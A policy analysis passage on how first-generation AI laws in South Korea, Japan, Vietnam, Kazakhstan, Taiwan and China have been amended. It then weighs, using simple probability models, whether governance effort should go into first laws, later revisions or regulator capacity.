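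Much of this depends on subordinate rules. For example, the government's draft decree of September 2025 set the threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁶ calculations. But Lee (2026) finds in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the definition of high-impact AI is still unclear, because the decree mostly leaves the ministry to judge how widely a system is used and how serious its risks are.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), which is very small compared with the 10 per cent of revenue that Korea's data protection act now allows. For at least a year from January 2026, the science ministry is generally not investigating or fining companies unless AI causes serious harm, such as a death, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

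The ministry announced this grace period because companies wanted more time. One lawmaker had proposed delaying the act until January 2029, and in a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98 per cent said they were not ready to comply. A delay would have required another Assembly vote, while the ministry could announce a grace period itself. Although it won't appear in a list of amendments, the grace period has probably affected companies more than any amendment so far.

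### The first two amendments

The December 2025 amendment merged nine bills with support from both main parties. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*, it requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy goods and services, and gives grounds for exempting those bodies from liability for damage the products cause. It also requires the government to consider the views of disabled and older people in AI policy, and allows it to help people on low incomes pay for AI services. Other provisions support start-ups and research institutes.

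The Assembly did not change the regulatory rules and penalties that companies and campaigners had argued about, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved as President Lee steps up* (Yoo, 2025).

Some of the support measures could not start until the government wrote detailed rules. It approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026, a week before those measures were due to take effect, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). The decree specified which AI products get priority in public purchasing, who qualifies for help with costs, and how a government-backed venture fund can support start-ups. Little in the decree changed the obligations of companies that sell high-impact systems.

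The cabinet approved a second amendment on 13 October 2026. Organisations that produce AI training data in government projects will have to supply it to AI Hub, a public library. They can refuse in order to protect trade secrets, personal data, copyright or national security (연, 2026, *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과*). The amendment is due to take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation, which implies the Assembly had already passed it when the cabinet met.

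Both amendments count as substantial under the five-part test because each created a duty. The first applies to public bodies and the second to organisations doing government-funded work. The AI Basic Act's time to first substantial revision is therefore 1.0 year, and it has had two substantial amendments in less than two years. Under the stricter test, which counts only broad revisions, it has had none.

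### Bills that would change the main duties

Members of the Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and several would change what AI companies must do. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes bills from the governing party, the main opposition and a smaller left-wing party.

Two of the bills concern labelling. A bill of 8 July would end the duty to label work in which AI only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours or filling in a background. It also contains exemptions for cultural products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026). Under a bill from late July, developers of a model would add a machine-readable marker, and businesses that build services on the model would add a label that people can see.

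A bill of 26 June would establish that developers may use non-personal data for training, which the data protection act does not regulate. The October amendment also dealt with training data, but only with making publicly funded data available.

Other bills would add duties. One would let the state designate models that threaten national security and manage them directly. Another would make companies set limits in advance on the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A third would treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact.

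On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the Assembly's science committee and the other two were still open for public comment. Digital Policy Alert lists the July labelling bill as under deliberation, and its entry for the June bill on training data, *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on use of non-personal training* (2026), gives the same status. There is no sign that the June bill or either labelling bill has become law.

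The definition of high-impact AI was still unclear in November. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, described a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The act's duties apply to businesses that "provide" AI. The bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally, so it need not tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang did not claim that this reading was correct, but said the act should rule it out (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). It is also unclear whether AI that sets insurance premiums or trades shares counts as high-impact.

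At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher for the Assembly, said the act did too little to settle who pays when an AI agent causes harm. But Jeong wanted an assessment of the likely costs and effects before legislators added any rules.

On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that ministries should first try to handle AI problems by amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or by changing subordinate rules, before writing new laws. It made exceptions for defence and national security, which the act does not cover, and left room for separate laws in areas such as AI data centres. The committee would rather clarify companies' existing duties than add new ones, but it would legislate quickly if misuse of AI endangered people's lives or basic rights and existing laws could not deal with it.

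The committee was reacting to a sharp rise in proposals. Between the opening of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, members introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). That is about 16 a month, up from between three and four. Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so these numbers are a much better measure of demand for change than of how much the law will change.

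### Laws in Japan, Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Taiwan

Most Asian governments still rely on voluntary guidelines for AI, as Linklaters points out. Four others have followed Korea with a statute.

| Law | Enacted | In force | Main duties on companies | Left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 | January 2026 | Labelling, risk management, safety measures | Fines, until at least January 2027 |
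| Japan, AI Promotion Act | May 2025 | June to September 2025 | Cooperation with government policy | Policy details, through a government plan |
| Kazakhstan, Law on Artificial Intelligence | November 2025 | January 2026 | Labelling, risk management, banned uses | Detailed rules from the ministry |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | December 2025 | March 2026 | Checks before high-risk systems go into use | Detailed rules, and compliance by existing systems |
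| Taiwan, AI Basic Act | December 2025 | January 2026 | Warnings on high-risk products | The definition of high risk |

Japan's act contains no fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies, which are supposed to cooperate. The act also requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures. But it sets no date for the review, unlike the three-year review clause in Japan's data protection act, so nobody can plan for it. Korea's act requires the government to write a new AI plan every three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not the End but the Beginning*. This gives ministers a regular chance to rethink their policy, but it doesn't require them to re-examine the act.

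Vietnam's law places more demands on companies than Japan's. The Vietnamese law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must have it assessed against the law's requirements and notify the science ministry. Providers of medium-risk systems mainly have to be open about what the system does and explain it to regulators on request.

Linklaters describes a one-year grace period for Vietnam's AI law, while Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* says the law will take effect in phases over four years. The details of enforcement will come during those phases. The AI law also replaced Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI, a short chapter that the National Assembly had put in a law on the digital technology industry only six months earlier. The chapter does not count as a first-generation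 law because the digital technology law covered much more than AI.

Taiwan's act mostly gives instructions to the government. It sets out seven principles and has the digital ministry develop a system for classifying AI risks. Linklaters finds that the only firm duty on companies is to attach warnings to products the government deems high-risk. The rules that matter to companies will mostly come later, from the ministry or in other statutes, so campaigners who missed the debate on this act missed little.

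Kazakhstan's law also sorts systems by risk, and it bans some uses, such as manipulating people without their knowledge. Parliament passed a companion law on the same day to adjust other statutes. Since Kazakhstan often amends many laws at once, as it has done with data protection, the first change to its AI law may well come in an act mainly about something else.

No legislature had substantially amended any of these four laws by the end of 2025. Three of them were less than two months old at that point, so the lack of amendments is not evidence of lock-in.

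### How China revises without a statute

China had no general AI statute at the end of 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in its 2025 plan. Meanwhile, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies have regulated AI through subordinate rules.

| Issued | Subject | In force | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
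| December 2021 | Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Users can switch off personalised recommendations |
| November 2022 | Synthetic media | January 2023 | Labels on realistic fakes, and consent before editing someone's face or voice |
| July 2023 | Generative AI services | August 2023 | Duties on training data and generated content |
| March 2025 | Labelling | September 2025 | Visible labels, plus hidden markers in the file |

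The synthetic media rules date from 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They covered generated text, but much of their detail concerned altered faces, voices and video. The regulator published a draft on generative AI the following April and issued the final measures in July, less than eight months after the synthetic media rules.

The rules became much easier to comply with in the three months between the draft and the final version, before anyone had to follow them. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, whereas the final measures require them to take effective steps to improve its quality. The regulator also excluded systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

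None of the later rules repealed the earlier ones. The 2023 measures require providers to label images and video as the 2022 rules specify, and the 2025 rules set out how to do it. This is the same kind of layering as in Singapore's Computer Misuse Act, except that it occurred in subordinate rules.

China passed no AI statute in these years, so a count of statutes would miss the four sets of binding AI rules that Chinese companies faced in less than four years. In such a system, access to the regulator matters more than early influence on a statute, and it matters again each time the regulator issues new rules.

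### AI rules in older laws

Some of the most important changes for AI developers have come through data protection law. Japan's July 2026 amendment lets companies use and share some personal data without consent for "statistical processing". The bill defined this as producing statistics or similar analysis that draws general trends from large amounts of information, where the risk to individuals is low. In April, Nakazaki's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* described the bill as a targeted reform rather than a rewrite of the 2003 act.

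The definition excludes information about individuals. Training a model to recognise general patterns in medical images would seem to fit the definition well, but a model that could repeat details about a particular patient would fit it badly. So the exception's value to AI companies will depend on how the Japanese commission interprets it.

Korea's August 2026 amendment relies on the regulator's approval instead of a general definition. PIPC gives two situations in which an organisation can reuse personal data it lawfully collected for another purpose. One is where using pseudonymised or anonymised data would make developing the AI very difficult, and the other is where the development is in the public interest. The law firm BKL says removing identifying details can make data much less useful, or even make developing a model impracticable.

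Korean officials had already tested the idea. Under a programme called a regulatory sandbox, they gave individual projects exemptions lasting two to four years. Developers of delivery robots and of software that detects phone scams used these exemptions to train their systems on video and voice recordings. The amendment turns the temporary exemptions into a permanent procedure. Organisations that use sensitive data must assess the risks first and disclose this use in their privacy policies. Applicants whose technology closely resembles an approved case will get a faster review.

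In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min (2026) sees reliance on the commission's approval as the amendment's central feature. The Assembly has in effect left many of the hard choices to the regulator, which can change its practice without asking legislators to amend the act again.

China's legislature took a lighter approach when it added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. It puts no specific duty on companies. Like Korea's first amendment to the AI Basic Act, it mainly sets out what the government will do.

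Older Korean laws also cover some of the harms that worry the public most. Since 2024, election law has banned AI-generated fakes of candidates in the 90 days before a vote, and another law has made it a crime to view sexual deepfakes. Lee compares these laws with the AI Basic Act using the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The act would only require xAI to label the images or face a fine of up to 30 million won, whereas a person who makes such images to distribute them can go to prison for five years under the law on sexual violence.

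In December 2025, Korea's National Assembly also added AI to the title and several articles of an existing law on digital technology in industry, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Assembly adopted Bill on Partial Amendment to the Act on Promotion*. Someone who followed only the AI Basic Act would miss all of these changes.

### How much can one or two years show?

Korean legislators amended their first AI law within about a year of passing it, and again before its second anniversary. At least in Korea, this already rules out the simplest version of the lock-in claim, which is that passing a first AI law makes legislators reluctant to amend it.

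But support measures are the easiest part of an AI law to change. They offer contracts, money or data, so few people have a reason to fight them, which probably explains why the parties could merge nine bills into one. The rules for high-impact AI are harder to change. Lee reports that Korean companies consider the act too burdensome, while civil society groups think it does too little to protect people, so any change to those rules is likely to anger one side or the other.

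The absence of such a change so far is almost no evidence that the act's core duties are locked in. Asian legislatures first revised the older technology laws at a rate of about 5 per cent a year in the laws' early years. If the Assembly had the same 5 per cent chance of changing the core duties each year, the chance of no change in two years would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. If those duties were completely locked in, it would be 100 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after two years without a change, put the chance of lock-in at only 53 per cent.

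Ten years without a substantial revision would be more informative. An estimated 43 per cent of the older laws went that long without one, so the same reasoning would raise the chance of lock-in to about 70 per cent. Even then, legislators might have left the duties alone because they were satisfied with them. The quickest broad revision to any of the 35 older laws, in Kazakhstan, took 2.5 years. The Korean Assembly could leave the core duties of the AI Basic Act alone until the middle of 2027 and still be no slower than that.

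The evidence is also early. Compliance costs are supposed to protect a law once companies have paid them, but Korean companies have so far faced little risk of a fine, and many start-ups had not prepared. The Korean grace period could end in January 2027 and the Vietnamese one in March. If the governments start enforcing the rules then, companies will have more reason to pay for compliance, and later attempts to change the core duties will test lock-in much better than anything that has happened yet.

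## Should AI governance effort go into first laws or later revisions?

Funders, campaign groups and officials must decide where to put their effort long before anyone can tell whether the duties in Asia's first AI laws will last. Some people would concentrate on first laws, and others would wait until lawmakers know more. A third group would build lasting expertise, which is useful whenever a legislature takes up the subject.

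### The case for first laws

The best evidence for concentrating on first laws is Freitas-Groff's finding that the result of a close referendum still affects policy decades later. A first law also determines which officials will write the detailed rules and advise on the next amendment, so an early success can lead to others.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that acting early on poor information can work better than waiting for good information. Closing borders slows an epidemic most when it is done before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Likewise, if many traders use the same flawed automated tool, regulators may need to step in before the losses appear. But this supports early action more than an early statute, because a financial regulator may already have the power to order a fix.

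Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) want Southeast Asia to take part in global discussions of AI safety now, before others settle the policies and norms without it. Their report, *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, written for the non-profit AI Safety Asia and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, also recommends building skills and institutions, so they would not put all the effort into first laws. Vietnam was the first Southeast Asian country to pass an AI law, according to Fulcrum, so many first laws in the region are still to come.

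### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) compares delaying regulation to holding a real option, a finance term for the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Regulators who wait can still act once they know more, so the benefits of passing a rule now have to make up for the lost flexibility. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, accepts that waiting leaves companies unsure what the law will require.

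In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) goes further and argues that new technology rarely needs new law. In his view, legislators have to guess where a technology is going, and the companies with most at stake are the best organised, so they tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Agencies take so long to update those rules that the technology has often moved on. Dickinson would keep the law general, let courts apply old principles to new cases, and allow new technology until someone shows that it does harm.

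For example, Dickinson argues that Americans can already sue when a chatbot makes false and damaging claims about them. Liability for defamation depends on whether someone published the statement and was at fault, not on whether a person composed the words. Dickinson admits that some cases are harder, such as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can trace the error to a particular decision. Even then, courts could presume carelessness or hold the maker liable without proof of fault.

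This approach suits countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and India, where judges develop much of the law case by case. It suits Japan, South Korea and Vietnam less well because their courts work mainly from codes, although those codes also contain general rules on negligence.

Dickinson's main cautionary example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into government computers, but amended it in 1996 to cover almost any computer connected to the internet and to let private parties sue. When computers became common at work, prosecutors and employers could argue that breaking an office computer policy was a federal offence, a reading the Supreme Court rejected only in 2021. Much of the trouble therefore came from a revision, as it did with several Asian computer crime laws.

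Dickinson also agrees with the people who favour first laws that early rules are hard to undo. They conclude that a good rule is worth fighting for, while Dickinson concludes that having no rule is safer. Evidence of lock-in can't settle this disagreement, because it strengthens both arguments.

The value of waiting depends on how likely a later revision is. Suppose a licensing rule for large AI models is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 8 units of harm, and that legislators will know which by the next revision. If they put the rule in the first law and never reopen that law, the average gain is 1 unit (half of 10 minus half of 8). If they leave it out, they gain nothing unless a revision comes. At a revision, they would add the rule only if they had learned that it does good, so the average gain would be 5 units (half of 10).

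If nobody can remove a bad rule, leaving it out is better whenever the chance of a revision is above one in five. But suppose legislators can remove a bad rule at a revision as easily as they can add a good one. Passing the rule now is then also worth 5 units if a revision happens and still worth 1 if none does, so waiting is never better. This calculation ignores the rule's effects before the revision, but it shows that waiting is better only if rules are harder to remove than to add.

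The Asian record partly supports that condition. Most revisions added duties, offences or powers, and South Korea took two decades to end its certificates' privileged status. Sri Lanka is a counterexample because its parliament loosened some data protection duties before companies had to comply with them.

### The case for lasting expertise

Preparing is an option between committing now and waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice for companies considering AI. If they expect better AI soon, full deployment today can become less attractive than waiting or running a small pilot. This is most likely when the system they install now would be hard to replace and the pilot teaches them skills they can use later. But if companies learn much more from full deployment, that learning can outweigh the value of waiting.

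*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building their ability to regulate well later. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative both to leaving AI companies alone and to restricting powerful models until developers prove the models safe.

Winter and Bullock think AI could transform society within about ten years, that nobody knows how best to govern it, and that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that starts only when the risks are obvious will probably be too late. They want officials to have information about the most advanced systems, staff who can test them, and secure ways to share findings with allies. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers. They think taxpayers would bear most of the cost and companies very little.

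This position still usually requires a narrow first law, because compulsory reporting and protection for whistleblowers tend to need a statute. Its supporters also have to trust the governments that will use the new powers. Winter and Bullock write about democracies, and the same powers would be riskier where courts and opposition parties are weak.

Countries can also gain influence through expertise, without passing a law. According to Brookings' *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in the first pilot of an international testing programme.

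### A simple timing model

How much a first law matters depends partly on whether legislators will revise it before AI becomes far more capable. The simplest model assumes that an unrevised law has the same chance of a major revision every year. If the median wait is m years, the chance of a revision within t years is:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

If the median time to amendment is 10 years, a law has a 24 per cent chance of being amended within 4 years and a 62 per cent chance within 14. The estimated median for the 35 older Asian laws is 9.0 years, which implies a chance of about 7 per cent a year. The table also shows other plausible medians.

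| Median wait | Where it comes from | Revised by late 2030 | Revised by late 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Hypothetical, if AI laws change much faster | 43% | 86% |
| 7.5 years | Laws passed since 2010 | 31% | 73% |
| 9.0 years | All 35 laws | 27% | 66% |
| 10.5 years | All 35 laws, broad revisions only | 23% | 60% |
| 13 years | Upper end of the uncertainty range | 19% | 53% |

The two dates come from recent forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Patel's main reason is that AI research, like the kind of mathematics AI has already mastered, has well-defined problems and results that a computer can check.

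Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil still gives a chance of about 20 per cent that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts that chance above 50 per cent. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep speeding up their own development for long without more computing power and data. The two dates mark different events, since AI could match the best experts without automating all work.

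Under Patel's forecast, a first law passed now has about a one in four chance of a major revision before AI matches the best experts. Under Erdil's, it has about a two in three chance of a revision before full automation.

The model's constant rate overstates early revision. Only about 15 per cent of the older laws had a substantial revision within four years, compared with 27 per cent in the model. By fourteen years the figures are close, at 68 per cent for the laws and 66 per cent for the model. Revisions also take time to come into force. If companies get two years to comply, roughly as they did in Japan, the model's estimate of the chance that a revision is in force falls to 14 per cent for late 2030 and 60 per cent for late 2040.

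The model can also allow for uncertainty in the forecasts. If advanced AI has its own constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of a years, the chance that a revision comes first is a / (a + m). With m at 9, this is 4/13, or 31 per cent, for a median arrival in late 2030, and 14/23, or 61 per cent, for late 2040. These are close to the figures for fixed dates, so treating the forecasts as exact makes little difference to the result.

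In some forecasts, powerful AI could arrive before even a first law takes effect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force thirteen months after it passed. People who take the one-year forecast seriously should work on what ministries and regulators can already do.

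All these comparisons assume that a revision after advanced AI arrives would come too late. That is plausible if AI's arrival quickly settles who controls it. If AI's effects spread over many years, as they might on Erdil's view, later revisions would still matter and the first law would be less decisive.

### How much easier would later influence have to be?

Suppose a campaign group wants a particular rule in force when advanced AI arrives. With a given budget, it has probability p₁ of winning the rule in the first law and p₂ of winning it at a revision. A rule in the first law survives until advanced AI arrives with probability s, and a revision comes in time with probability r. Working on the first law therefore succeeds with probability p₁ × s and waiting succeeds with probability p₂ × r, so waiting is better when p₂/p₁ is greater than s/r.

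In the six data protection laws compared earlier, legislatures replaced 5 of 36 features and modified 22. This suggests that a rule has roughly an 86 per cent chance of surviving a revision if only replacement counts as losing it, and roughly a 25 per cent chance if any noticeable change counts.

| | Advanced AI in late 2030 | Advanced AI in late 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a revision comes in time | 27% | 66% |
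| Advantage needed for waiting, if only replacement counts as a loss | 3.6 times | 1.4 times |
| Advantage needed for waiting, if any noticeable change counts | 3.0 times | 0.8 times |

If advanced AI arrives in late 2030, waiting for a revision is worthwhile only if the same budget is at least three times as likely to succeed then as it is with the first law. Under the looser definition of survival, the required ratio rises from 3.6 to about 6.5 if we use the 15 per cent seen in the older laws instead of the model's 27. If advanced AI arrives in late 2040, working on the first law and waiting for a revision are much closer in value, and a group that cares about exact wording that legislators often change should wait even if it is slightly less likely to succeed at the revision.

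These thresholds are probably too low, because a revision may not deal with the rule the group wants. Japan's legislature revised its data protection law three times before it added administrative fines. If only half of revisions deal with the relevant rule, the thresholds for the looser definition roughly double.

Nobody has good data on whether it costs more to influence a first law or a later revision. Revisions give campaigners some advantages, since they can point to actual harm and a scandal can weaken business opposition, as the Coupang leak did in Korea. But by then companies are better organised and know exactly which duties they dislike. Early influence can also be cheap for a large company. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that Google committed 2.1 million US dollars to developing Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, which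 drew on a Google report recommending cloud computing. That was a strategy rather than a law, but few campaign groups could spend as much in one country.

### Are AI laws like the older laws?

Legislators may revise AI laws faster than they revised data protection laws. The technology changes faster, more voters care about it, and Korea amended its AI act after a year. The hypothetical five-year median in the first row of the timing table allows for this. Even with that median, the chance of a major revision by late 2030 is below one half, and Korea's amendments have so far not changed the main duties on companies. Faster revision would make it more attractive to wait, but whatever a campaign won at the revision would also not last as long.

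Foreign rules may matter more than any of these laws. Chua and colleagues say the United States, China and Europe dominate global AI rulemaking because they have most of the computing power, talent and money. If a company designs one model for the whole world around the rules of the strictest large market, a small country's law may have little effect on it.

That objection is weaker for decisions about local use. On 10 January 2026 Indonesia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because it had generated sexual images of real people. The Lowy Institute reports that Malaysia also imposed a ban and the Philippines then announced one. Indonesia had no AI statute at the time, so a government can put pressure on a foreign AI company without an AI law.

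CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* reports that data centres in Southeast Asia support the training and use of AI worldwide, and that Microsoft announced a $2.2 billion investment in Malaysia in 2024. The region's rules on data centres could therefore affect AI abroad, though companies can build their next data centre in another country if the rules are too strict.

The enforcement objection is more serious. Chowdhury and Das, two former civil servants from Bangladesh, write that the country's early 2026 AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments and an oversight committee with powers like a court's. They expect one of the main bodies, a data governance authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the technology ministry, most with no background in machine learning. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an ethics council that still did not exist when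 they wrote in April 2026.

Richer governments have trouble too. Chowdhury and Das report that only 8 of the EU's 27 member states had formally named their national enforcement bodies, although the deadline was August 2025. Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, find that AI policies in the region are mostly voluntary and contain few enforceable safeguards.

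In the model, the value of winning a rule is multiplied by the chance that officials will enforce it. A rule with a 20 per cent chance of enforcement is worth a fifth as much as one certain to be enforced, whether it is won in a first law or a revision. When enforcement is likely to improve, revisions become more valuable relative to first laws, but funding the regulator may be worth more than either. If that funding raised the chance of enforcement from 20 to 60 per cent, it would triple the value of every rule the regulator handles.

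Chowdhury and Das still want poorer countries to start regulating AI now, because it is already distorting credit decisions and people are using deepfakes against women. They want governments to start with one well-funded regulator, trained civil servants, databases that can exchange information, and rules for two or three sectors instead of the whole economy. An unenforced law can also do harm by leading people to think they're protected when they aren't.

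### Where to put the effort

The regulator's mandate looks like the best part of a first law to focus on. Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore kept the single data protection regulator they started with, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took nine to 28 years to move enforcement from ministries to a commission. These are only six cases, but none of the legislatures moved enforcement from a single regulator to ministries.

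A capable regulator is useful under both short and long forecasts. It can issue guidance within months, and it can prepare the next amendment, as Korea's commission did before the Coupang leak. Its mandate should therefore provide staff, a protected budget and the power to demand information, as well as list its duties. Roupakia and colleagues also recommend independent oversight bodies with enforcement powers.

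Dickinson's warning about incentives applies here. The US drug regulator gets blamed when it approves a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who suffer because it delayed a good one, so its staff have reason to be too cautious. An AI regulator could become too cautious for the same reason. It would help to require the regulator to publish reasons for its decisions and to make those decisions easy to appeal.

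Delegated powers suit details that go out of date quickly. Winter and Bullock want definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Korea left the threshold for the most powerful models to a decree, since any number may soon be too high or too low. Delegation matters a great deal if advanced AI arrives by 2030, because officials can change a decree much faster than most legislatures have revised a law.

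The danger of delegation is that a later government inherits the same powers. Legislators can limit this danger by delegating only technical matters, such as thresholds and test methods, and keeping criminal offences and limits on speech in the statute. Bangladesh's experience with online offences shows how much a change of government can matter, even when parliament has to vote.

Another approach is to write broad standards into the law. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Dickinson points out that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, because someone has to judge each case. Standards stay useful longer, but they need capable courts and regulators, which are scarce in some of the countries now writing AI laws.

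Review clauses are easy to win because they impose nothing on companies at first. Japan's three-year clause was followed by revisions five and six years apart, which is too slow if the shorter forecasts are right. If a law took effect in 2028, a review after three years would begin to produce amendments in about 2031. People who expect advanced AI by 2030 should ask for a first review after one year, or for one that begins automatically after a serious accident. On Erdil's forecast, a three-year clause could produce two revisions before 2040. Under either forecast, a fixed date is much better than the open-ended review in Japan's AI act.

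Preparing drafts for the next time a law is reopened takes little work, but keeping them current takes a good deal. In the constant-rate model, a law with a median wait of 9 years has an average wait of 13, because a few laws go unrevised for a very long time. A team that follows only one law could have little to do during those years. If it follows four such laws that change independently, the average wait for the first revision is just over three years.

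A group that covers several countries, or several technology laws in one country, therefore gets far more chances for the same money. It can also offer its drafts to a ministry writing a first law or decree. The calculation overstates the gain somewhat, because laws in one country tend to change together, and a team that covers four countries will know each of them less well than a local team would.
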